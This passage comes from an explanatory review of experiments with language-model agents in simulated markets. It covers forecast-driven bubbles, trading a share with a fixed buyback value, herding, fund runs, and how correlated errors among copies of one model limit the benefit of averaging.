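If the other four models had kept forecasting 60, two trend followers would have had little chance of starting a bubble. If those two forecast the last price plus twice the last price change, as in the earlier calculation, any disturbance shrinks by about a fifth per round. The price becomes unstable only when four of the six models follow this rule, though fewer could make it unstable if they added a larger multiple of the last change.

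The other models did not keep forecasting 60. If even GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had done so, their two forecasts would have held down the average, and the price could not have risen much above 650. It rose well above that, so the agents that should have steadied the market had started following the trend.

The payment rule gives the models a reason to stop forecasting the fundamental value once the price moves far from it. A forecast earns nothing if it misses the price by more than 7, so a forecast of 60 earns nothing once the price passes 67, however well it reflects what the share is worth. This may also explain why identical markets ended so differently, since small random differences in the early forecasts could decide whether the price leaves the range in which forecasting the fundamental value still earns something. The models would then do least to steady the price when it is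 far from the fundamental value, much like the fundamentalists in Barberis and colleagues' model once they have sold all their shares.

If a group of agents is tested too briefly before deployment, the test can miss bubbles that form later. In 6 of the 50 runs, the market was fairly calm for the first half (25 rounds) and then had a bubble.

Randomness in the models' outputs was not the only source of the variation. At the lower temperature of 0.3, 11 of 20 runs still had a bubble, though none of the bubbles came late. The researchers tried only this one combination of six models. Other combinations might nearly always be stable or nearly always unstable, and the next experiment produced a bubble in every run.

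### One newcomer among five trend followers

To see how a capable model adapts, the researchers put one copy of Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Each newcomer forecast 60 at first, then began following the trend, as people and simulated agents do when they switch to whichever forecasting rule has recently worked best.

Switching to trend following was the sensible response to the task, because if the other five forecasters push the price to 200, a forecast of 60 misses by 140 and earns nothing. A newcomer that refused to switch would not have prevented the bubble either, since five trend followers out of six are enough to make the price unstable. Its refusal would only have lowered the highest possible price from 955 to about 806.

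The two newcomers switched in different ways, and the bubbles changed with them:

| Sixth forecaster | Rounds from start to peak | Rounds for the price to halve | Its points per round | Points per round of the Qwen3-14B copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 | 388 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 | 406 |

GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted from mixing the fundamental value with the trend to relying on the trend alone. The price took 40 per cent longer to climb to its peak than with six copies of Qwen3-14B, but GPT-5 Mini earned less than the Qwen copies alongside it.

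Gemini-3-Flash soon began to base its forecasts on what it expected the other forecasters to predict, and it earned much more than they did. The informed speculators in De Long and colleagues' second model similarly profit by anticipating feedback traders. Gemini-3-Flash also had an advantage from its training, since it sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in the instructions. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of knowing the experiment.

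*Machine Spirits* describes GPT-5 Mini as dampening volatility and Gemini-3-Flash as exacerbating it. The first description is generous, because every market with GPT-5 Mini still had a bubble. Disturbances still grew from round to round, only more slowly. A slower climb would help if it gave an exchange or a regulator time to step in, but nobody could do so in these markets. The price also took slightly longer to come down, so it was wrong for longer. Gemini-3-Flash made little difference to the climb and mainly shortened the fall. A shorter fall would hurt anyone who had bought with borrowed money, but it also brought the price back towards 60 sooner.

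The experiment shows that a model's behaviour among copies of itself is a poor guide to its behaviour among other kinds of forecasters. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash produced the steadiest market, with a price of exactly 60. A single copy placed among trend followers began following the trend within a few rounds and profited from it. A developer who tested only the first market would classify the model as a fundamentalist.

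Some evidence suggests that models also shift between the two strategies when given real prices. In *Generative Agents and Expectations*, Gusella and Vicario (2025) asked a model how likely it was to act as a fundamentalist or as a trend follower, given information about the S&P 500 at different times between 1990 and 2020. Its answers broadly matched the proportions that economists had estimated for actual investors. However, models' training data includes a great deal about the dotcom boom and the financial crisis, so the match may partly reflect memorisation.

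### Forecasting without trading

In all these laboratory markets, the models only made forecasts. They had no money to lose and, more importantly, could not sell. An investor who thinks a share worth 60 is overpriced at 900 can sell it and profit if the price falls. A forecaster who thinks the same can only predict a low price, which earns nothing until the bubble bursts. These laboratory markets therefore give capable models a stronger incentive to follow the trend than a real market might.

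Experiments with people suggest that trading would not necessarily reduce bubbles. In *Bubble Formation and (In)Efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz compared participants who only forecast the price, participants who only chose how much to buy or sell, and participants who did both. Prices strayed from fundamental value in all three versions, but further when people chose quantities. Some bubbles recurred and reached three times the fundamental value.

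The result was more favourable in the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), where models from Anthropic and Google gradually replaced noise traders, who place random orders. The larger the models' share of the market, the more closely the price tracked its proper level. Random traders are an easy standard to beat, though, because they never respond to a wrong price. The market also had only one family of models at a time, so no model had to adapt to a different kind of trader, which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had to do.

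Six forecasters are also very few. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a simulation called TwinMarket with up to 1,000 investor agents, in which optimism spread from agent to agent and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. Having more agents evidently does not prevent bubbles by itself. It is unknown whether models from different firms would also produce bubbles in a live market, because none of the surveyed studies recorded how such agents act together in one.

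## Do language models that trade or withdraw money follow the crowd?

In four experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents traded or withdrew money instead of only forecasting. The experiments differed in why other people's actions mattered to the agents. In two, agents traded a share with a fixed final value, so other people's purchases raised its price but not its final value. In the third, earlier traders had useful information, which could make their purchases worth copying. In the fourth, investors who left a fund reduced what remained for those who stayed.

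### Trading a share worth 14

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each of 20 copies of one model four shares and 100 units of cash, and let them trade for 30 rounds. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 per round with equal probability, cash earned 5 per cent interest per round, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout, unlike in the 1988 market of Smith and colleagues, where the value fell every period. Agents could not borrow, or sell shares they did not own. Each round, a computer collected their orders and chose the price at which the most shares would change hands.

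In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran almost the same market for 20 rounds with 14 models. The table shows the typical gap between the market price and a price of 14 when all the traders were copies of one model (the square root of the average squared gap). Only Henning and colleagues also ran markets with people, and the human figure is for the average price across 19 of those markets.

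| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | – |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | – |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| People | 20.7 | – |

Henning and colleagues conclude that language models mostly trade like the rational investors of economics textbooks, while Ouyang and Sui emphasise bubbles and human-like mistakes. Their results are more alike than their conclusions. The typical gap was below 3 for four of the six models in the first study and for eight of the 14 in the second. Ouyang and Sui's average price across all models rises above 14 and falls back, but a minority of the models account for most of this. Llama 3.1 strayed furthest,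 but only about half as far as people had. Llama 3.3, a newer model of the same size, hardly strayed at all.

The models in Henning and colleagues' study also went wrong in different ways. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash. GPT-3.5 pushed the price up steadily, and it never came down. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price fell well below 14 and recovered as the buyback approached.

The two studies do conflict on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which kept the price within about 1 of the right level in Henning and colleagues' market but missed by 4 or 5 in Ouyang and Sui's. The prompts don't explain this in any obvious way. Ouyang and Sui told their agents that the share was always worth exactly 14, while Henning and colleagues let theirs work it out, which if anything should have made Ouyang and Sui's market calmer.

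Other differences between the studies could also help explain why their results differ. Henning and colleagues' agents saw the buyback price in every round, along with a warning about paying more than 14 near the end. They also had to keep their orders within a set range, which was 20 per cent either side of the last price in the version for people. Ouyang and Sui describe no such limit. A limit can slow a bubble but can't prevent one, because a price that rises by 20 per cent per round gets from 14 to more than 100 in 11 rounds, and the price in one of the human markets did reach 102. The prompt that Ouyang and Sui published lists only the last three rounds of prices, which might make a short rise look like a lasting trend. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so any of them could be responsible. The difference could also be due to chance, since Henning and colleagues ran only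 three markets per model.

Henning and colleagues also report that their agents ended up with similar wealth, and take this as a sign of similar strategies. Wealth is a poor test of that in a calm market, because strategies affect average wealth only when the price differs from what the shares are worth. An agent that never traded would have finished with about 674 units on average, with its shares valued at 14 each, and an agent that traded only at 14 could have expected the same.

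Ouyang and Sui's data contain a clearer sign that the agents behaved alike. In the markets with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, the agents' wealth did not differ at all, which suggests that hardly any shares changed hands. Twenty copies that all value a share at 14 have no reason to trade with each other. If no orders match, the reported price is the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, so it can be right without a single trade. The apparent stability of such a market doesn't show what would happen if someone needed to sell many shares.

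### Mixed markets

Both teams also put different models in one market. Henning and colleagues used four copies of each of their six models. The price stayed near 14 in two of three runs, and the third had a smaller bubble than people usually produce.

Ouyang and Sui ran markets that paired two models, with 12 copies of each. In several pairs, the mispricing fell between the levels each model produced on its own. For example, adding DeepSeek V3 to a market of GPT-4o Mini made the price much more accurate. But some pairs did about as badly as the worse of the two models, and they suggest that the speculative agents drew the others into overpaying.

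The ban on selling borrowed shares is another possible reason. Twelve sensible agents own 48 shares between them, and the other 12 start with a total of 1,200 units of cash, enough to buy all 48 at 25 each. Once the sensible agents have sold their shares, they can't sell borrowed ones, so they are out of the market, like the fundamentalists in Barberis and colleagues' model.

### Chasing rises and selling winners

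Ouyang and Sui looked for two habits in individual agents that push the price in opposite directions. The first is extrapolation. After a 10 per cent price rise, agents raised their forecasts of price growth over the next ten rounds by 4 to 6 percentage points, although the share was still worth 14. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors, whose trades often have little to do with their stated expectations. Because each agent responds more strongly, it adds more to the loop gain, and fewer agents are needed to make a price unstable.

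The second habit is the disposition effect, a tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. This is a negative-feedback strategy. Agents were 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when their shares were worth more than they had paid. Ouyang and Sui treat this as a human error that the models have picked up. But they assign a cost of 14 to the shares agents received at the start, so an agent that has bought nothing has a "gain" exactly when the share is overpriced. Selling is then sensible, so we can't tell the bias from good judgement in these data.

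Ouyang and Sui also used a language model to score the agents' written plans. When the price was above 14, the plans mentioned momentum and reselling at a higher price more often. Some agents apparently knew that they were overpaying and expected to find a buyer, as some hedge funds did in 1999. However, Ouyang and Sui counted any price above 14 as a bubble, even 15.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the agents' instructions. Ouyang and Sui told every agent in a market to follow more, or to follow less, one of 20 habits or ideas that economists have linked to bubbles. They do not give units for their results, which make sense only as average prices. The average was 17.0 without any extra instruction.

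| Habit or idea | Agents told to follow it more | Agents told to follow it less |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that this time is different | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Chasing price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| Minding losses more than gains | 14.1 | 16.8 |

The first three rows show that a few sentences can make the same models much more or much less prone to bubbles. The last two show that a bias can steady a price. Agents that minded losses more than gains kept the price almost exactly at 14. Selling winners seems to have steadied the price too, though that difference could be due to chance.

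It is less clear why the discouraging instructions worked. They told agents both to avoid a habit and to focus on the share's fundamental value, so the reminder about value may explain much of the effect. Every agent in the market also received the same instruction. Real trading firms write their own prompts, and a firm that wants its agent to profit from trends has no reason to discourage trend chasing.

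### Learning from other traders

The agents in these markets could work out what a share was worth without watching other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested a case where other traders knew something useful. They used four language models to repeat an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

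An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70 per cent of the time. Over eight rounds, the traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and everyone sees what earlier traders did. A computer starts the price at 50 and changes it after each trade. Before every round, each trader decides what to do if the signal is white and what to do if it is blue, so the experimenters can see whether the signal affects the decision.

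In the first version, the computer sets prices as if every trade reflects a private signal. After one purchase, it raises the price to 70. If the next trader sees white, two signals point to 100 and the asset is worth about 84 to her on average, so she should buy. If she sees blue, the two signals cancel out and the asset is worth 50, so she should sell. The same rule holds after any sequence of trades, because the price already reflects everything that earlier traders have revealed.

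In the second version, the computer sets prices as if there were only a 14 per cent chance that a trade comes from someone with a signal, so it moves the price slowly. The traders have the correct figure, which is 95 per cent. After two purchases the price is only 58. A trader who sees blue should then value the asset at about 69, because the two purchases are stronger evidence than the blue signal. The trader should therefore buy whichever signal appears, which is herding.

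Hansen and Lee averaged the choices of the four models. The breakdown of the human choices comes from Hansen and Lee (2026), a later set of slides with the same title.

| Choice | People, price reacts fully | Models, price reacts fully | People, price reacts slowly | Models, price reacts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
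| Herd: trade with the majority on either signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Contrarian: trade against the majority on either signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Make the same trade on either signal when there is no majority | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee say that following either signal is rational. They conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles because the models never herded, though people rarely did either. The largest difference is that professionals often stayed out of the market or ignored their signal for no clear reason, while the models nearly always used theirs.

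Following the signal was also a mistake in many rounds of the second version. Herding would have been profitable in 37 per cent of the models' choices, but the models did not herd in any of them. People missed about nine out of ten such opportunities.

In one round, four purchases and one sale had raised the price to 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, which is correct only for someone who has seen no trades. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 after white and 83 after blue. Selling after a blue signal would have gained about 32 by the model's valuations, but would actually have lost about 21 on average.

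The same oversight explains the contrarian choices in the first version. In one session, after several sales had lowered the price to 15.5, an agent decided to buy even though it had seen a blue signal. It thought that a 30 per cent chance of 100 made the asset worth 30, but the asset was worth about 7. Contrarian trades like this push against the price movement, and because the fall was justified here, they slow the price's move to the right level.

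Llama 3 mentioned the market trend or past trades in 31 per cent of its explanations in the second version, but it followed its own signal every time.

### Does the profit motive bring herding back?

A bank that uses such a model for trading would presumably want it to herd when that was profitable. Hansen and Lee report that the models do herd when guided to maximise profit, but in this part of the experiment the prompt included advice on when to herd. A program compared the price with the asset's expected value after each of the two possible signals. If the asset was worth more than the price in both cases, the prompt included the statement that it was "optimal to follow the herd and buy", so the agent only had to follow the advice.

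With these prompts, the models herded profitably in 47 per cent of their choices in the second version, and their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency per decision. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75 per cent of choices, while Nova Pro never did.

A general instruction to make money had no such effect. Hansen and Lee told some agents to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits, and others to act as rational agents who use all available information. Both groups' choices stayed close to those in the original experiment. Changing the value of the currency from nothing to a million pounds per unit also made little difference. To maximise profit, an agent still has to infer information from other people's trades, and most of these models did not. A more capable model might, and the lack of herding among these four older models would then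 not predict its behaviour.

Herding can also lead to more herding. Once the models had been told when to herd, the share of choices in which herding was profitable rose from 37 to 82 per cent, probably because each herding trade made the record of past trades more one-sided. But a trader who ignores her own signal adds no new information. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first two traders both see white, the wrong signal, and buy. The third then buys whichever signal she sees, and a long run of purchases may be based on those first two signals.

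Whether the models followed their signals also depended on the signals' colours. When the usual convention was reversed, so that red meant the asset was probably worth 100 and green meant it was probably worth 0, Claude 3.5 did the opposite of what its signal implied in every choice. Llama 3 began to buy on either signal. Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

### Withdrawing from a fund

Copying others is profitable in Hansen and Lee's experiment only because they have useful information, but in a run on a fund, investors can gain by following people who have none. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies a fund with 50 investors who own one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to withdraw 1 unit now or stay until the fund's investments pay out, and the other 20 always stay. The fund has to sell its investments at a discount to pay people who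 leave, so each withdrawal of 1 unit costs it 1.25 units.

Someone who stays while *W* others withdraw receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

where θ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how good the investments are. The fraction is 1 if nobody withdraws, and falls to 0.65 if all 29 of the other active investors do. This produces two thresholds:

| Quality of the investments (θ) | Payment for staying if nobody withdraws | Payment for staying if all 29 others withdraw | Other withdrawals needed to make leaving better |
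|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | none |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 27 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | leaving is never better |

Below 0.5, every investor should withdraw regardless of what the others do, and above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77), every investor should stay. Between these values, withdrawals are strategic complements. Investors are all better off if everyone stays than if everyone withdraws, but an investor who expects a run should join it.

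Anand and colleagues put two kinds of agent in this position. The first uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of what each action pays in each situation, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payment.

At first the agent picks nearly all its actions at random, to find out what reward each one brings. By the end of 500,000 rounds, it does this less than 1 per cent of the time.

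These agents learned to all withdraw when θ was below about 0.56 and all stay when it was above. That threshold is an agent's best response if each of the 29 others decides by tossing a coin. The second group was 30 copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, which each made one decision after reading the payment formula. They all withdrew when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.76, but between those values some withdrew and others stayed.

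The copies disagreed even though they had identical prompts and a temperature of zero. Anand and colleagues analysed their written reasoning at θ = 0.55. Some copies stayed because they expected the others to see that staying was best for everyone. Others left because they expected everyone to play safe, assumed that each copy was equally likely to stay or leave, or prepared for the worst. The copies worked out almost exactly how many withdrawals would make leaving better, but they couldn't use the formula to predict what the others would do, and they had no shared way of guessing.

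When each copy instead received a slightly inaccurate private reading of θ, they all reasoned the same way. Each assumed that the others would leave if their readings fell below some threshold, and worked out what that threshold should be (about 0.57 with small errors). Some still left while others stayed, but only because their readings differed, and the number of withdrawals became much easier to predict. The copies coordinated better with less accurate information because an agent can use its private reading to estimate what others have seen, but has to guess how they will interpret an exact public figure.

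### Why the trial-and-error learners leave a sound fund

The language models and the Q-learning agents differed most when the fund could fail. Anand and colleagues redefined θ so that the investments paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payment was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should make the same choices, and the language models did. The Q-learning agents now stayed only when θ was at least about 0.85, well above the point where staying is best whatever the others do.

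If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, the average payment is 1.6, and an agent that has learned this will stay too. Each failure of the fund then lowers the agent's estimate by a tenth, so five failures in a row reduce it to 1.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.94, below the certain 1 from leaving. The chance of five failures in any given five rounds is only 1 in 3,125, but such a run is very likely at some point over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

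The agent then leaves, so it stops learning what staying pays. It would discover its mistake only by randomly choosing to stay several more times, and by then it rarely chooses at random. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too.

The fund fails for all its investors at once, so in the same round everyone who stayed lowers their estimate of the return from staying. Investors who leave also reduce the payment to those who remain, which lowers their estimates further. A small chance of failure can therefore lead to a run on a fund that nobody has a good reason to leave. Slower learning delayed the run but did not remove its cause.

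### How much depends on the payoffs

In this fund, a withdrawal gives other investors a reason to leave only because it hurts those who stay. If the fund could sell its investments without a discount, the payment for staying would be 2θ whatever others did, though Q-learning agents might still leave after a series of failures. With a discount that makes each withdrawal cost 1.05, the outcome depends on other investors only when θ is between 0.50 and 0.54. The top of this range rises to 0.76 at a cost of 1.25 and to 0.97 at 1.35, which covers nearly every fund worth staying in. When the language models had private readings of θ, their unnecessary withdrawals increased with this cost about as much as the theory predicts. But Q-learning agents with precise private readings withdrew at almost every value of θ when the fund could fail, whether the discount was small or large.

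The harm a way of learning can do also depends on the payoffs. In one test, Anand and colleagues had failed funds still pay investors 0.75, and reduced the payment from successful funds to keep the average the same. The Q-learning agents then started to stay at a value of θ about 0.2 lower, and no longer left when staying was clearly best. In another test, all the investors could withdraw and the fund could run out of money, leaving those at the back of the queue with nothing. This made leaving risky too, but the agents withdrew even more often, until θ reached about 0.95, because staying had become worse still: anyone who stayed was certain to get nothing if the money ran out.

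In Hansen and Lee's experiment, the models followed their own signals whether the price reacted fully or slowly to each trade. This was the best policy when the price reacted fully, but an expensive one when it reacted slowly. A change in how the market sets prices can therefore turn an agent from a good trader into a poor one even if its behaviour stays the same.

The agent's design matters most in the middle range, where the payoffs don't determine what to do. Even the wording of the problem made a difference there. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money and called the choices Action A and Action B, more copies of DeepSeek R1 expected the others to cooperate, and fewer chose the equivalent of withdrawing. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious about money.

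Anand and colleagues attribute the difference between their two kinds of agent to AI architecture, but the agents also had different information. The language models read the payment formula and decided once, so they had no past losses to remember. The Q-learning agents never saw the formula and learned only from experience. A language model that keeps notes on its results, as the trading agents of Henning and colleagues and of Ouyang and Sui did, has both kinds of information. It might also leave a sound fund if it gives too much weight to a recent loss, but no experiment has tested this yet.

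## Does it matter that the agents make the same mistakes?

Suppose many traders estimate what a share is worth, and the price settles at their average estimate. If some guess too high and others too low, most of their mistakes cancel and the price is close to the right level. If they all guess too high for the same reason, adding more traders like them doesn't correct the price. Copies of one language model are an extreme case of this, since they share their training and often read the same news.

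### What averaging removes

Let the variance of each agent's error be σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. To find the variance of the average of *N* errors, add up the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances between different agents, each equal to ρσ², and divide by *N*²:

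variance of the average error = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

As the number of agents grows, the first term shrinks but the second stays the same, so the total can't fall below ρσ².

Suppose a single agent's estimate is typically off by 10, which makes σ² = 100, and ρ is 0.5. The variance of the average is 100 for one agent, 5 + 50 = 55 for ten agents and 0.05 + 50 = 50.05 for a thousand. The typical error (the square root of the variance) falls from 10 to 7.4 with the first ten agents, and the next 990 reduce it only to 7.1. Other correlations give these typical errors:

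| Correlation between agents' errors | 1 agent | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Even a weak correlation matters in a large population. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are only as accurate as ten independent ones. The formula also leaves out any constant bias, such as overvaluing every share, which averaging doesn't reduce either.

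### How much of their error do models share?

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the correlation between the errors of copies of the same model, for 15 models that anyone can download. The models gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. For the median model, the correlation was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The error of a team of 30 copies was a median of 1.7 per cent lower than that of a single copy. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, it would have been 74 to 79 per cent lower.

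On any one question, the copies' answers scattered randomly around the model's average answer, and averaging them removed this scatter. But that average was usually wrong, and every copy shared the error. Three rounds of discussion reduced the copies' disagreement by 93 per cent but left the shared error unchanged. Agreement between copies is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

The errors of two different models were less correlated, at 0.59, which would make 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy made errors 6.6 per cent smaller than teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model on its own.

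Most of these models were small, but larger commercial ones also share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters independently give an event a chance of about 30 per cent and it happens, both forecasts are about 70 percentage points too low. The same is true of human forecasters, so the figure doesn't show how much of the correlation is due to similarities between the models.

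### Correlated trades

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies the same formula to trading decisions. It splits each agent's order into a corrective part, proportional to the gap between the fundamental value and the price, and a remainder. Suppose a share worth 120 trades at 100, and an agent normally buys 1.2 shares for each unit of the gap. The corrective part is 24 shares, so if the agent buys 30, the remainder is 6. The remainder might be a response to a recent trend, an analyst's opinion or a shortage of cash. When many agents trade, unrelated remainders mostly cancel, but correlated ones push the price in one direction.

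The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, recent trends, levels of volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were on average, the more their remainders agreed. Coming from the same company made no clear difference. Together, the two factors explained 48 or 58 per cent of the variation in agreement between pairs, depending on the measure of capability.

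The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. By the formula, the variance would be 0.011 for ten such agents and almost exactly 0.010 for a thousand. Nearly half the variance would therefore remain however many agents were added.

The researchers conclude that more capable models can pose a greater risk to the whole system. This doesn't follow from the higher correlation alone, because the floor is ρσ² and capability can reduce σ². Suppose two models share a variance of 0.010. If they are weak and each adds random variance of 0.030, their correlation is 0.25. If they are strong and each adds only 0.005, their correlation is 0.67. The floor is 0.010 in both cases, and the strong models are more correlated only because they have less random variation. The researchers accept that capability can work in both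 directions, but they report one floor for the whole panel, so we can't tell from it whether the floor rises with capability.

The remainders are also not necessarily mistakes. The researchers calculated them from the price gap alone, although trends and analysts' views also varied between scenarios. If two models both buy a little more when analysts are optimistic, this counts as a correlated remainder even if buying more is sensible.

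The 21 pairs give less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would, because each model belongs to six of them. One unusual model therefore affects more than a quarter of the data. The comparison between companies is weaker still. The paper's list of capability scores names eight models, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven contains only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to support the paper's claim that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlated failures.

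*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well models understand their teammates, provides some separate evidence for the link with capability. Copies of one model failed together far more often than independent agents would, and the model-specific part of that excess grew with the model's accuracy. Mixing models removed that part, but some questions were hard for all of them.

### Agreement on the right price and on the wrong one

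Correlated trading can be useful, as it was in the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, where language models tracked the share's value better than the noise traders they replaced. The models had a fairly accurate signal of that value as it jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90.

When all the traders were language models, the model that responded most strongly to a price gap did best:

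| Model | Shares ordered per unit of price gap | Average distance of the price from fundamental value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and the pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a strong enough response would overshoot in this market, as in the earlier example of traders who all sell when a price is too high.

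The researchers then added eight market comments to every agent's prompt in each round. When these were a mixture of ordinary comments, the price still followed the value better than it did with noise traders alone. In another version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. If that were true, a share with a displayed value of 120 would be worth only about 92 to 96, so an agent that believed the comments would sell it at 100.

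This false commentary reversed the benefit of having more language models. When the models made up the whole market, the price was five to seven times as far from fundamental value as it was with noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were ordinary, but only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did so when they were false.

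The loop gain helps to explain why agreement can have such different effects. Add a shared error *u* to the earlier equation:

*x*(next) = *g* × *x*(now) + *u*.

The agents' corrections determine the gain *g*, and their common mistake determines *u*. If *u* is the same every round and *g* is between −1 and 1, the deviation settles at *u*/(1 − *g*). With *u* = 1, that is 2 at a gain of 0.5 and 10 at a gain of 0.9. If *u* is instead a new random error each round, the variance of the deviation settles at the variance of *u* divided by 1 − *g*², which is 1.3 times the variance of *u* at a gain of 0.5 and 5.3 times at a gain of 0.9 or −0.9.

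A shared mistake can thus keep a price wrong even in a stable market. It does more damage when the agents' corrections are very weak or so strong that they nearly destabilise the price. But stronger corrections don't help if the agents are wrong about the value itself. If they all believe that a share worth 120 is worth 94, they will push the price to 94, and stronger corrections will get it there sooner.

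The false-commentary experiment is a limited test of shared errors. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the results partly measure how well the models follow instructions. Each condition also had only three runs. Most importantly, the comments misled agents in only one direction. A better test would give half the agents comments that overstate the value and the other half comments that understate it. If the price then stayed near the right level, that would show that the damage in the original experiment came from the errors being in the same direction.

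Models can also follow opinions without being directly told to trade on them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes the Fin-Bias study, in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. If many trading agents read the same analyst, their errors could become correlated even if they run on different models.

### Why firms might choose the same model anyway

Firms might use the same AI model even if shared mistakes are harmful. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why, using a theoretical model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own review or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

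For example, suppose there are three applicants and only one is any good. A firm's own review ranks her first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 20 per cent. For the algorithm, the figures are 55, 25 and 20 per cent. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Other firm uses its own review | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own review | 41.3% | 39.6% |
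| Firm uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 40 per cent chance of hiring the good applicant, compared with 41.3 per cent when neither does. When the algorithm fails to rank her first, the first firm hires the wrong person. The second firm then finds her only 56 per cent of the time using the same ranking, compared with 65 per cent using a fresh review.

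Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist under fairly general conditions, but the loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. Neither paper includes a price that reacts to the firms' decisions, but the incentive they describe is relevant to trading. A trading firm that picks the most accurate model for itself has no reason to consider the harm of making the whole market more uniform.

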